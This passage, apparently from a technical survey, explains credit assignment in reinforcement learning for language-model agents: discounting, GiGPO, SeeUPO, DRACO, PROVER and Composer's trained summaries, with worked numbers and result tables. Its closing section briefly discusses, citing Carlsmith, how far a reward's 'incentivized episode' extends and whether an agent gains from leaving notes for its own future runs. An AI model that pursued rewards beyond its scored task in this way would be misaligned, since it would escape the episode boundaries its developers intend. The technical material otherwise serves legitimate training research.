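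Both methods keep each response's total but change the expected gradient. A weight that depended only on the text before a token would still favour the better choice at that point. But OAR's weights depend on the whole response, including the answer, and CSCR's depend on the token itself, so the offsets that a shared advantage adds to every token no longer cancel, as happened with "so" and "well". The effect on credit is clearest in a wrong response, where OAR gives extra blame to the tokens that the answer rests on. These may include a correct first line that the later mistake built upon.

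## Training with a discount factor below one

As most programs apply it, a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 also gives the tokens of a response unequal credit. The exact gradient of the discounted objective instead weights all tokens within a response equally and counts a long successful response less than a short one. Lowering $\gamma$ changes the objective, while PPO's $\lambda$ limits how far a reward directly reaches earlier tokens without changing the objective.

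### One weight for the whole response

Discounting runs from the first token, so a reward that arrives at token $T$ loses a factor of $\gamma$ for each of the $T-1$ steps before it. The discounted objective is

$$J_\gamma(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\gamma^{T-1} R(x,y)\right]$$

The quantity in the brackets is a single number for the finished response, so the REINFORCE derivation goes through as before:

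$$\nabla_\theta J_\gamma = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{T-1} R(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

The token-level view gives the same result. Token $t$ has a return-to-go of $\gamma^{T-t}R$, which the gradient multiplies by $\gamma^{t-1}$ because the token is chosen $t-1$ steps after the start. The product is $\gamma^{T-1}R$, which is the same for every token in the sequence.

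Early tokens in a response matter as much as late ones, and the discount affects only how responses compare with each other. With $\gamma = 0.999$, a correct answer's reward of 1 falls to 0.82 at 200 tokens and 0.14 at 2,000 tokens. A wrong answer with a reward of 0 stays at 0 whatever its length. If wrong answers receive −1, as in the experiments of Yuan and colleagues, discounting gives a long wrong answer a higher reward than a short one.

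Discounting can change which behaviour is best. In the earlier example, "check" led to a right answer 80 per cent of the time and "skip" 40 per cent. With $\gamma = 0.999$, 693 extra tokens halve the value of a success. If checking adds more tokens than that, "skip" has the higher expected discounted return.

Groups in which every answer is correct also produce a gradient when the responses differ in length, because shorter ones earn a higher discounted reward. GRPO's division by the standard deviation can make this gradient large, and moving $\gamma$ closer to 1 does not shrink it. In a group of two correct responses, 500 and 510 tokens long, the shorter gets an advantage of +1 and the longer −1, even when $\gamma$ is 0.99999.

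### The update that most programs use

Most reinforcement learning programs leave out the factor $\gamma^{t-1}$ and weight token $t$ by its return-to-go alone, $\gamma^{T-t}R$. (If the numbering starts at 0, the exponent is $T-t-1$.) Late tokens then count more. For correct answers with $\gamma = 0.999$, the weights are:

| Token | Exact gradient | Common update |
|---|---|---|
| First of 2,000 | 0.135 | 0.135 |
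| 1,000th of 2,000 | 0.135 | 0.368 |
| Last of 2,000 | 0.135 | 1 |
| First of 200 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Last of 200 | 0.82 | 1 |

The first token of the long answer gets about 13.5 per cent of the last token's weight. The common update still favours shorter answers, because a choice that leads to success quickly gets a higher return than one that takes longer. But the update no longer follows the gradient of $J_\gamma$.

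Nota and Thomas (2019), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, proved that in general it does not follow the gradient of any objective. In their example, an agent makes two choices and earns 1 only if both are right. Let $p$ and $q$ be the chances of getting each one right, controlled by separate weights $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$. The common update moves the two weights by

$$F_1 = \gamma\, p'\, q, \qquad F_2 = p\, q'$$

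where the dashes stand for derivatives. If these were the slopes of some objective, differentiating $F_1$ by $\theta_2$ would have to give the same result as differentiating $F_2$ by $\theta_1$. The results are $\gamma p' q'$ and $p' q'$, which differ whenever $\gamma$ is below 1.

They also show that the update equals the gradient of the discounted value from the start, plus $(1-\gamma)$ times the gradient of the discounted value from each later state the agent visits. These later terms ignore how new weights would change which states the agent visits. Each token therefore trains partly as if the response had begun at that token.

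The common update with a discount factor below one can push weights the wrong way when the same weights control many decisions. Suppose a change in a model's weights would raise the expected reward by 3 units through the first token of a 2,000-token response and lower it by 1 unit through the last. If the only reward comes at the end and the length is fixed, the exact gradient favours the change. The common update at $\gamma = 0.999$ opposes it, because it shrinks the benefit to about 0.4 units and leaves the loss at 1. Nota and Thomas construct a more extreme case, with $\gamma = 0$ and rewards along the way, in which the update drives the agent to the worst possible behaviour under both the discounted and undiscounted objectives.

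All eight algorithms they reviewed, including PPO, leave out the factor, and only one of the eight papers points this out. They acknowledge that these methods work well in practice and that nobody has fully explained why. This may be partly because many users care about the undiscounted reward and lower $\gamma$ only to reduce noise. *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) treats the update without the factor as an approximation to the undiscounted gradient and shows that its bias is at most proportional to $1-\gamma$. For a 100-token response and $\gamma = 0.999$, the first token still gets 91 per cent of the last one's weight. However, *Revisiting Estimation Bias in Policy Gradients for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives an example where leaving out the factor leads to a much worse result.

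According to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), nearly all training frameworks set $\gamma$ to 1, where the two forms coincide, and researchers have rarely tried other values. The survey suggests lowering $\gamma$ as a simple way to control length.

### Discounting the reasoning but not the answer

Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, tested that idea. Their reward for a whole response is

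$$R = \gamma^{K} r_{\text{correct}} + r_{\text{format}}$$

where $K$ is the number of tokens between the tags that mark the model's reasoning. The tokens of the final answer and the formatting don't add to $K$, and the reward for correct formatting keeps its full value. This is the exact form, apart from what it counts as delay. All tokens of a response share one reward, so GRPO or RLOO can use it without modification.

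With the entire response discounted instead, accuracy on GSM8K fell by 0.5 to 1 percentage point. The model sometimes left out tags that the checker needed, or dropped zeros from long numbers.

Their theory explains why accuracy need not suffer. If a model succeeds with probability $p$ and its successful responses have an average length of $L$, then for $\gamma$ close to 1

$$J_\gamma \approx p\,\big[1 - (1-\gamma)(L-1)\big]$$

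As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the model with the higher $p$ ranks higher, and length matters only when two models have the same $p$. Ayoub and colleagues use David Blackwell's strong definition of optimality, which requires a policy to be best for every $\gamma$ above some threshold. They prove that such a policy has the highest achievable success rate and, among policies with that success rate, the shortest successful responses on average.

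The threshold can be very close to 1, though. If one model is right 80 per cent of the time in 1,000 tokens and another is right 79 per cent of the time in 500, the discounted objective is higher for the less accurate model unless $\gamma$ is above 0.999975. The paper's general formula for a safe value depends on the number of possible states, which is enormous for text. Ayoub and colleagues therefore chose $\gamma$ by experiment, lowering it as far as they could without reducing accuracy on the training problems. The proof also concerns the best policy in a finite set, and does not guarantee that gradient training will find it.

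They trained four models with GRPO, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3 8B on GSM8K and MATH, and Phi-4 and Qwen2.5-14B on a mixed set of mathematics problems. A drift penalty against a regularly updated reference model kept the responses from shrinking too fast. Accuracy is in per cent and length in tokens:

| Model and test | Accuracy, $\gamma = 1$ | Accuracy, discounted | Length, $\gamma = 1$ | Length, discounted |
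|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | 91.1 | 91.1 | 218 | 170 |
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 80.9 | 81.1 | 125 | 109 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH | 64.8 | 64.6 | 491 | 385 |
| Llama 3 8B, MATH | 24.5 | 24.8 | 328 | 258 |
| Phi-4, AMC 2023 | 51.0 | 61.0 | 1,134 | 716 |
| Phi-4, AIME 2025 | 14.0 | 19.3 | 1,264 | 800 |
| Phi-4, Minerva | 28.5 | 29.9 | 554 | 318 |
| Phi-4, Olympiad | 36.9 | 35.7 | 1,060 | 708 |
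| Qwen2.5-14B, AMC 2023 | 50.0 | 59.5 | 737 | 582 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, AIME 2025 | 10.0 | 10.7 | 891 | 700 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, Minerva | 27.2 | 27.4 | 522 | 437 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, Olympiad | 35.1 | 34.8 | 798 | 684 |

The first four rows are the most reliable because each averages three training runs. In those rows, responses became 13 to 22 per cent shorter and accuracy changed by less than 0.3 points. The ten-point gains on AMC amount to about four problems out of 40, so they are weak evidence that shorter reasoning is better. Some discounted runs also generated more responses per prompt to make up for the shorter text, and larger groups give a better baseline.

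In another test, with a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, lowering $\gamma$ continued to shorten responses but could reduce accuracy, as the theory predicts.

### Discounting from turn to turn

Some systems discount between turns but not between tokens within a turn. One is Cognition's Kevin, which writes GPU kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors. After each attempt, it gets back error messages or a running time and tries again. A correct kernel scores 0.3 plus its speed relative to the standard PyTorch version, and an incorrect one scores 0.

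Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, made each turn a separate training sample. Its reward is a return-to-go over its own score and all later ones:

$$R_t = \sum_{i=t}^{n} \gamma^{\,i-t} r_i$$

with $\gamma = 0.4$, a value that Cognition's own announcement, *Kevin-32B* (2025), confirms. Suppose four successive kernels score 0, 0.9, 1.5 and 0. The rewards for the turns are then 0.6, 1.5, 1.5 and 0. The failed first attempt gets credit because good kernels followed it soon afterwards, while the failure at the end gets none. All the tokens of a turn share one advantage.

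This is the common form, which omits the outer factor. Because a score arrives at every turn, the exact gradient would give later turns less weight. It would multiply the fourth turn's reward by $0.4^3 = 0.064$, and the model would learn very little about late refinements. Without the factor, each turn's own score counts in full, which makes sense if the developers want both the first and last kernels to be good.

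With a discount factor of 0.4 per turn, each turn receives 40 per cent of the next turn's score, 16 per cent of the one after and 6.4 per cent of the one after that. The discount is milder when measured per token. If a turn takes 10,000 tokens, 0.4 per turn corresponds to about 0.99991 per token.

Cognition had first tried giving the whole run one reward, the score of its best kernel, but this did not show which turn had helped. Giving each turn only its own score failed to reward early attempts that led to better ones. The team then tried rewarding each turn with either the discounted sum or the discounted maximum of later scores, using discount factors of 0.4 and 0.8. It expected the maximum to work better, since a user wants one fast kernel, but the sum with $\gamma = 0.4$ improved most over eight turns. With fewer turns, the maximum with $\gamma = 0.8$ did better.

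During training, the model made 16 runs of four turns for each task, and GRPO normalized all 64 rewards together, which adds some noise. If every kernel scored 1, the first turn would have a reward of 1.62 and the last a reward of 1, so the last turn would get a negative advantage even though its kernel was just as good. This offset depends only on the turn number and roughly averages out, like the other offsets.

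On 100 new tasks, with 16 runs of eight turns each, Kevin produced at least one correct kernel for 82 per cent of tasks, against 56 per cent for QwQ-32B, the model it started from. A version trained on single attempts also reached 82 per cent, but its best kernels averaged 0.85 times the PyTorch speed, against 1.10 times for Kevin's. This supports training over several turns, but does not isolate the effect of the discount, because the single-attempt version had no later turns to learn from.

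Moonshot AI used a discount for efficiency in its web research agent, which averages 23 reasoning steps per task. According to the company's announcement, *Kimi-Researcher* (2025), the training method was mainly REINFORCE with an outcome reward $r$. In a correct run of $T$ steps, step $i$ gets

$$r\, \gamma^{T-i}$$

which is again the return-to-go without the outer factor. Moonshot's stated aim is to encourage shorter searches, since the first steps of a short success earn more than those of a long one. Applying the factor only to correct runs avoids rewarding long failures if wrong answers have a negative reward.

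The announcement gives no value for $\gamma$. If it were 0.95, the first of 23 steps would get 32 per cent of the last one's weight, and the first of 50 would get 8 per cent. A search plan that succeeds only after 50 steps would thus have little influence on the update, although the final steps of the run would count in full. The exact form would give every step of that run 8 per cent. In both forms, the final answer still affects the first step, and the objective has no sharp cut-off. Moonshot reports that reinforcement learning raised the agent's score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, from 8.6 to 26.9 per cent, but does not report how much the discount contributed.

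### GRPO in simulated control tasks

In simulated robotics, rewards often arrive at every step, so the choice of $\gamma$ matters more. In *Learning Without Critics?*, De Oliveira, Frujeri and colleagues (2025) tested GRPO on five standard tasks: balancing a pole (CartPole), swinging up a two-link pendulum (Acrobot), driving a car out of a valley (MountainCarContinuous), and making a cheetah-like figure and a humanoid run. They trained each configuration ten times, for a million simulated steps.

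PPO, which uses a critic, did much better than GRPO on every task except CartPole. Other baselines without a critic, such as a running mean, did about as well as GRPO. On CartPole, the methods without a critic often beat PPO. PPO reached the maximum score there and then got worse, possibly because its settings did not suit such a short task.

A discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$ was often best for GRPO. The exception was HalfCheetah, which no method without a critic learned with $\gamma = 1$ and where GRPO did best at around 0.9. (The paper's list of tested values goes from 0.5 to 0.95, so the exact optimum is uncertain.) De Oliveira and colleagues point out that HalfCheetah is the only one of the five tasks in which episodes never end early. In the others, a fall or a success ends the episode early, which separates good runs from bad ones.

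The shared advantage probably adds to the trouble, through the extra noise that Jang described for rewards that arrive along the way.

PPO also updated more often than GRPO, an advantage unrelated to its baseline. It updated after every 128 steps in each of eight parallel simulations, while GRPO waited for whole episodes. HalfCheetah episodes last 1,000 steps, so over a million steps PPO got about 977 rounds of updates and GRPO got 125. In another comparison, PPO had to cut episodes short and use the critic to estimate the remaining reward in order to learn HalfCheetah, so using the critic only as a baseline was apparently not enough.

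Groups of eight generally did better than larger groups, in most cases even after the same number of updates. De Oliveira and colleagues suspect this is because the groups mixed unrelated episodes, since each simulation starts from its own random state instead of a shared prompt. That doesn't fully explain the result, because all the starting states come from the same distribution, so the mean of 64 returns should estimate the average better than the mean of eight.

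## Agents trained on runs of many turns

In each turn, an agent built on a language model writes text that ends in a tool call, such as a search query or a command to run a test. A program carries out the call and appends the result, and the model writes its next turn. Often a grader scores the run only when it is over. In ALFWorld, a text-based household simulator where an agent might have to clean a mug and put it in the coffee machine, a run can take 50 turns and over 20,000 tokens.

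Sequence-level training carries over almost unchanged. The trainer starts several runs of one task from the same state, subtracts the group's mean score from each run's score, and applies the result to every token the model wrote in that run. Write $a_k$ for the model's text in turn $k$, $o_k$ for the tool's reply and $h_k$ for everything before turn $k$. The probability of a run of $K$ turns is

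$$\prod_{k=1}^{K} \pi_\theta(a_k \mid h_k)\, P(o_k \mid h_k, a_k)$$

The weights $\theta$ appear only in the first factor. Taking the logarithm and differentiating removes the tools' factors, as in the derivation by Shen and colleagues, and leaves

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[(R-b)\sum_{k=1}^{K} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_k \mid h_k)\right]$$

Training doesn't depend on how the tools work. The trainer only has to leave the tools' text out of the loss, because the model didn't generate it.

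For these agents, the objective horizon is the whole run. Suppose a coding agent writes a test in turn 3 of 40 that exposes a bug in turn 35, and writing it raises the chance of success from 50 to 70 per cent. Without discounting, turn 3 has an advantage of 0.2, the same as a last-minute edit that raises the chance by 20 points. Kevin and Kimi-Researcher were trained with discounting from turn to turn, which would give the early test less credit.

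### Luck in the tool results

When a model uses tools, a run isn't strictly one action, because the model's choices no longer fully determine what happens. The same query can return a useful page one day and an error the next. Ahmadian and colleagues defended the bandit view partly by arguing that once a token is chosen, the resulting text is certain. That argument fails with tools, but the gradient formula doesn't depend on it.

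Luck adds noise to the advantages. Suppose an agent can either search the documentation or guess. The search tool works 80 per cent of the time, and the agent then succeeds in 90 per cent of runs. If the tool is down, or if the agent guesses, it succeeds in 40 per cent. The success rate for searching is therefore $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.4 = 0.8$, twice the rate for guessing. But some runs will fail because the tool was down, and in those runs the decision to search gets a negative advantage even though it was the right choice. Among runs that search, the reward has a variance of 0.16, of which 0.04 comes from whether the tool was up.

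An outage that hits the whole group does less harm than one that hits only some of the runs. It lowers every run's reward and therefore the group's mean, so subtracting the mean removes most of its effect. The mean of the other runs is still a valid baseline, because the model's choices in the run being scored don't affect it.

### Comparing actions taken from the same state

Agents return to the same web page or the same kitchen many times, often because they are repeating earlier steps, whereas hardly any two answers in a group of mathematics answers are still identical after the first few words. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) uses these repeated visits to compare single actions without generating any extra text.

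Their method, GiGPO, computes two advantages. The first is the ordinary one for the run, $A^E$. For the second, the trainer collects every visit to the same environment state across the group's runs. It gives the action taken at each visit a discounted return,

$$R_t = \sum_{k=t}^{T} \gamma^{\,k-t} r_k$$

with $\gamma = 0.95$ per step, and subtracts the mean return of all the visits to that state. This gives a step advantage, $A^S$. Both can also be divided by a standard deviation, as in GRPO. The tokens of an action get $A^E + \omega A^S$, where Feng and colleagues set the weight $\omega$ to 1 without tuning it.

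One of their examples comes from WebShop, a simulated online shop. On a page of search results, one run clicks the second item, finds that it's wrong, goes back, clicks the first item and buys it. Another run clicks "next page" from the same results and never finds the product. If success pays 10 and the purchase comes one step after the right click, the returns and step advantages are:

| Action on the results page | Discounted return | Minus the mean |
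|---|---|---|
| First item (right) | 9.50 | +3.48 |
| Second item (wrong, then corrected) | 8.57 | +2.55 |
| Next page | 0 | −6.02 |

The right click and the wrong one get different numbers only because of the discount. With $\gamma = 1$, both would get the same number, because both belong to a run that succeeded.

Feng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, in groups of eight runs. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over three training runs:

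| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5B | WebShop, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 54.4 | 51.5 | 80.4 | 68.7 |
| RLOO | 69.7 | 52.1 | 75.5 | 65.7 |
| GRPO | 72.8 | 56.8 | 77.6 | 66.1 |
| GiGPO, divided by standard deviation | 86.7 | 65.0 | 90.8 | 72.8 |
| GiGPO, not divided | 86.1 | 67.4 | 90.2 | 75.2 |

The method outperforms GRPO by a large margin on ALFWorld and adds about half a second to a six-minute training step. Removing either of its two advantage terms made the 1.5-billion-parameter model clearly worse.

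A later comparison is less favourable to GiGPO. In *Using Experience Twice*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran GiGPO and GRPO on the same two benchmarks with Qwen3 models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. GRPO was the strongest of the existing methods on ALFWorld at both sizes, and on WebShop at the larger size. GiGPO beat it only on WebShop with the smaller model. The cause is unclear. GiGPO relies on repeated visits to the same state, and early in the training run that Feng and colleagues examined, more than a fifth of the state groups contained ten or more visits, which Feng and colleagues attributed to invalid actions and loops. A model that made fewer invalid actions and looped less would give GiGPO fewer visits to compare.

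If no state recurs, the step advantage is zero and GiGPO reduces to GRPO. This fallback is reasonable, but it could be the usual case for a coding agent, whose files differ slightly after every edit. Feng and colleagues suggest matching similar states, not just identical ones. *Hierarchy-of-Groups Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (He et al., 2026) instead makes the grouping stricter by also sorting visits by how much history they share, since an agent with five steps left is in a different position from one with forty-five.

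GiGPO's effect on the objective is mixed. The run's advantage still applies to the whole run at full weight. The step advantage uses the common form of discounting, so without the division by the standard deviation, the first of 50 steps gets only 8 per cent of a final reward. The mean it subtracts also isn't a true baseline. When a run comes back to a page, the trainer compares the earlier click's return with an average that includes the return from the later visit, which depends on that click.

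### Is GRPO biased over many turns?

Mishra and colleagues argue that GRPO is inherently a single-turn method. When each turn earns a reward, GRPO computes every turn's advantage as the run's total reward minus an estimate, made at the start, of the expected total. The advantage of turn 30 therefore includes rewards from the first 29 turns, which the agent can no longer influence, and its baseline doesn't account for what happened in those turns. They call the difference from the true advantage a bias and write that it grows linearly with the number of turns.

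Their formula for the difference is correct. With $V(h_k)$ for the expected future reward at turn $k$ and $A_k$ for the true advantage of the turn,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=1}^{K} r_j - V(h_1) \,\Big|\, h_k, a_k\right] = A_k + \underbrace{\sum_{j<k} r_j + V(h_k) - V(h_1)}_{c(h_k)}$$

The term $c(h_k)$ is fixed before the model writes turn $k$, so by the baseline proof it adds nothing to the expected gradient. Mishra and colleagues give that proof earlier in the same paper to justify subtracting any quantity that depends only on the state. The shared number is therefore a biased estimate of a turn's advantage but still gives an unbiased gradient. *SeeUPO* (Hu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) draws the same distinction for training without a discount.

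The offset $c(h_k)$ averages zero over all runs at every turn, because past rewards plus expected future rewards average out to the total expected at the start. However, its spread grows. Suppose a run has ten subtasks, each worth 1 point and each solved half the time, independently of the others. At the tenth turn, the offset has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1.5. The total reward has a variance of 2.5, while the one reward not yet determined has a variance of 0.25. Using the return-to-go would remove nine tenths of the noise at that turn, which is a good reason to use it when rewards arrive during the run. With a single reward at the end, there are no past rewards to remove, and only the outdated baseline adds noise.

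### What does bias the gradient

The proof needs samples from the current model. Suppose that when the trainer sampled a run, the model chose between two tools with equal probability, and that by the time of the update it favours the first by 60 to 40. Let the offset be +0.6 and the two tools equally good. The derivative of the log-probability with respect to the log-odds of the first tool is 0.4 when the run used that tool and −0.6 when it used the other. Under the old probabilities the offset contributes

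$$0.6 \times (0.5 \times 0.4 - 0.5 \times 0.6) = -0.06$$

which pushes the model away from a tool for no reason. Weighting each choice by the ratio of its new to its old probability removes this error. Clipping then brings some of it back. After a good early turn, the offset can make the advantages of all later choices positive. Clipping blocks the upward push on choices that have already become more than 20 per cent likelier and leaves the push on the others, so equal pushes no longer cancel.

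Long runs make stale samples hard to avoid, because the weights may change several times while an agent is still working. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the code editor company Cursor deals with this. Cursor trained Composer 2, its coding model, from an open model with about a trillion parameters. Some machines generate runs while others update the weights. Cursor sends new weights to the generating machines quickly, even mid-run, so that the later tokens of a long run come from a more recent model. It never trains on the same prompt twice.

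Cursor also dropped GRPO's divisions by length and by the standard deviation. Dividing by the standard deviation magnifies tiny differences in behaviour when all the runs in a group are equally correct.

### Updating the last turn first

Hu and colleagues at Alibaba look for a guarantee that training without a critic reaches the best possible policy over many turns, which is a stronger requirement than an unbiased gradient. They argue that none of the usual methods provides this guarantee. For GRPO this follows from the clipping problem, but their case against RLOO is weaker. They prove that REINFORCE with a group baseline converges if rewards are bounded, runs have a limited number of turns and $\gamma$ is 1. They still count it as failing over many turns because an undiscounted setting is hard to satisfy there, but developers choose $\gamma$ themselves, and the paper's own experiments stop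 every run at ten steps.

SeeUPO treats each turn as a separate agent, gives all of them the same final reward, and updates the last turn first. To see why this order could help, suppose the model chooses between plans X and Y in turn 1. Plan Y succeeds half the time. Plan X succeeds only if the model picks the right follow-up in turn 2, which it currently does 20 per cent of the time. Training both turns at once shifts the turn 1 choice towards Y. If the model first learns to pick the right follow-up every time, plan X always succeeds, and training turn 1 then shifts the choice towards X. This is backward induction, which solves a short game by starting from its final move.

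After each turn's update, the trainer can reuse the old runs by multiplying each run's advantage by the ratio of the new to the old probability of its later turns. If the probability of the follow-up has risen from 20 to 100 per cent, runs that contain it count five times as much, so the value of plan X estimated from the old runs becomes $0.2 \times 5 = 1$.

The proof assumes that when a turn is updated, all later turns are already optimal, and that updating one turn does not change the others. In practice, neither assumption holds. A clipped update would raise the follow-up only from 20 to about 24 per cent, so plan X would still look worse than plan Y. All the turns also share the same weights, so an update for turn 1 can undo some of the update just made for turn 10.

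SeeUPO still outperformed GRPO and PPO on average across AppWorld, where agents carry out tasks through the programming interfaces of simulated apps, and BFCL v4, a test of function calling. With Qwen3-14B, it averaged 60.8 per cent, compared with 42.4 for GRPO and 39.4 for PPO. With Qwen2.5-14B, it averaged 53.1 per cent, compared with 42.8 for PPO, the best rival. GRPO collapsed during training in one of the four settings. The reverse order also did better than other orders. Hu and colleagues did not compare SeeUPO with RLOO, the critic-free method that comes closest to meeting their conditions.

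### Moving credit to the steps a judge names

Many agent tasks have no automatic check for success. *DRACO* (Gandhi, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) scores runs on such tasks with a rubric, a list of criteria that a second language model, the judge, writes for each task after reading the group's runs. The judge marks each run on every criterion and identifies the steps responsible. A run that passes $p$ criteria and fails $f$ gets the reward $(p-f)/(p+f)$, and GRPO turns the rewards into one advantage $A$ per run.

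DRACO then moves this advantage around within the run. The quality $Q_j$ of step $j$ is the share of passes among the criteria that cite it, and a step that no criterion cites gets the average quality. In a run with a positive advantage, the weight $w_j$ of a step is $Q_j$, and in a run with a negative one it is $1-Q_j$. Each token of the step gets

$$a_j = A\, \frac{N\, w_j}{n_j \sum_k w_k}$$

where $n_j$ is the number of tokens in the step and $N$ the number in all the steps. Suppose a run with $A = 1$ has steps of 100, 100 and 200 tokens, with qualities of 1, 0.5 and 0. Their tokens get 2.67, 1.33 and 0. These add up to 400 over the run, as they would if every token got 1.

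Gandhi and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-27B on 90 AppWorld tasks, with GPT-5.4 as the judge. The table shows success rates on AppWorld's two test sets and on customer-service tasks from τ-bench, which played no part in training:

| Training signal | AppWorld, normal | AppWorld, challenge | τ-bench banking |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.4 | 49.7 | 15.8 |
| Real test results, equal credit | 80.0 | 59.9 | 17.6 |
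| Fixed rubric, equal credit | 81.1 | 60.5 | 19.4 |
| Fixed rubric, step credit | 81.9 | 59.4 | 18.7 |
| New rubric per task, equal credit | 82.1 | 59.3 | 19.7 |
| New rubric per task, step credit (DRACO) | 85.3 | 61.5 | 20.4 |

Most of the improvement came while every step still received equal credit. Training with a fixed rubric and equal credit did slightly better than training on real test results, perhaps because a dozen verdicts from a strong judge carry more information than one bit. Assigning credit by step raised the three scores by 3.2, 2.2 and 0.7 points with the new rubrics, but lowered two of them with the fixed rubric. On an older model, Qwen2.5-32B, DRACO reached 62.9 per cent on the normal set, while SALT, which assigns step credit from real test results, reached 66.2.

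DRACO changes the objective in two ways. First, training maximizes the judge's verdict on the whole run instead of success. Second, the step weights depend on the run's outcome and the judge's assessment, so the expected gradient is no longer the gradient of the expected verdict, even though each run's total advantage is unchanged. Steps of equal quality also get equal total advantage regardless of length, so each token in a 20-token command gets a hundred times the advantage of a token in a 2,000-token step. A long bad step in a failed run is therefore penalized lightly per token, the same effect that lengthened wrong answers under GRPO.

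Wu and colleagues use rubrics to adjust the advantages of single tokens. The model being trained reads the group's runs and writes several sets of criteria, and the trainer keeps the set whose scores best match the real rewards. The trainer then adds that set to the prompt and raises the advantage of tokens that become more likely. In the CSCR experiments, the direction of such probability shifts was nearly useless when the prompt merely praised or condemned a solution. Specific criteria may work better, since Wu and colleagues' method beat GRPO on ALFWorld by 12.1 points with the smaller model and 3.4 with the larger.

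### Rerunning only the pivotal part

VinePPO measured the value of every step by restarting from it, which would take a lot of compute for agents. PROVER, the method in *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Jung, Neelgund Ramesh and colleagues, 2026), restarts from only two points in each run it examines. A judge is given one successful run and the failed runs from the same group, and looks for a short stretch of turns that got past an obstacle on which the other runs failed.

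The trainer checks the judge's assessment by restoring the environment to its state just before the stretch and having the current model finish the task several times, then doing the same from just after the stretch. If the success rate is higher from the later point, the trainer adds the difference, times a constant, to the advantage of the tokens in the stretch. Otherwise, the tokens keep their ordinary GRPO advantage.

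PROVER's average over ALFWorld, WebShop and a question-answering task with search was higher than GRPO's by a relative 9.9 per cent with the 2-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model and 7.1 per cent with the 4-billion-parameter model. It also beat a version of GRPO that used the extra computing time for more ordinary runs, so the gain doesn't come from additional sampling alone.

Once a stretch is chosen, the measured difference is correct on average, but keeping only the positive differences biases the bonus upward. If a stretch makes no difference and the model succeeds half the time either way, eight restarts from each side will still produce an average bonus of about 0.1 before scaling, because the trainer keeps the differences that are positive by chance and discards the negative ones. These bonuses cancel only if the judge is equally likely to pick each of the equally good alternatives.

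Luck in tool results distorts credit in the same way, because Jung and colleagues assume that the stretch would play out identically if repeated. If a search happened to return an unusually helpful page, runs restarted after that point will do well, and the query gets the credit. The final reward still covers the whole run, so PROVER keeps the full horizon, but it biases the gradient towards moves that the judge flags in successful runs. It also requires an environment that a program can rewind, which rules out most live websites.

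### One reward across several contexts

A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, and a long run may exceed that. Many agent programs then replace the older text with a summary and carry on. Cassano and Rush, in *Training Composer for longer horizons*, explain how Cursor made this part of training:

1. The model works until its text reaches a fixed length.
2. The program inserts a request to summarize.
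3. The model thinks about what to keep and writes a summary.
4. It continues from the summary and a few notes on the state of the task, such as the remaining steps of its plan.

The cycle can repeat several times in one run. When the run ends, every token the model wrote in any segment, including the summaries, gets the same final reward, according to Cursor's report on Composer 2. *CompactionRL* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) also trains agents whose runs exceed the context window.

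The policy gradient remains valid when the context is reset. Each token's probability depends on the text the model could read when it wrote that token, and the run's log-probability is still the sum of the log-probabilities of all its tokens. A summary is an action like any other. If noting an odd system setting in a summary raises the chance of success from 40 to 60 per cent, those words have an advantage of 0.2, even if the setting comes up only 80 turns later in a context that contains nothing else from the first segment. The objective horizon can therefore be much longer than the model's context window.

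Cassano and Rush compared a trained model's summaries with those produced using a carefully written prompt several thousand tokens long. The trained model needed little more than a request to summarize. Its summaries averaged about 1,000 tokens instead of more than 5,000, and compaction caused half as many errors, whether the model summarized at 40,000 or 80,000 tokens. An early version worked for 170 turns to get Doom running on a simulated processor, and at one point cut more than 100,000 tokens down to 1,000. The comparison shows that training on summaries helps, but we can't tell from it how much the shared advantage slowed learning, because no version gave the summaries separate credit.

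Composer's final reward contains more than correctness. Cursor adds scores for coding style and communication, penalties for habits such as leaving items on a to-do list unfinished, and a charge for effort:

$$C(x) = \frac{(1+kx)^{1-q} - 1}{k(1-q)}$$

Here $x$ combines the numbers of tokens, tool calls and turns, and $k$ and $q$ set the shape of the penalty curve. With $k = 1$ and $q = 0.5$, the first unit of effort adds 0.83 to the penalty and the hundredth adds 0.10. An extra search therefore adds a lot to the penalty on an easy task and very little on one that takes hundreds of calls. A discount factor would also favour short runs, but it can shrink the reward for a success after hundreds of turns to almost nothing.

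### After the run

As with the summaries of Reddit posts, the horizon ends when the run is scored, so the gradient is the same whether or not the code breaks a month later. Later tasks don't affect the gradient either. If each run starts from a fresh copy of the project, an agent gets no reward for leaving a note there for its future runs.

Developers can move this boundary by choosing what counts towards the reward. Cursor also trains Composer on rewards derived from users' interactions with the released model, and can produce a new version about every five hours. A user's reaction to finished work can therefore affect the weights. In Carlsmith's terms, the incentivized episode would extend to the last reaction included in the reward, even if developers still call each task an episode.
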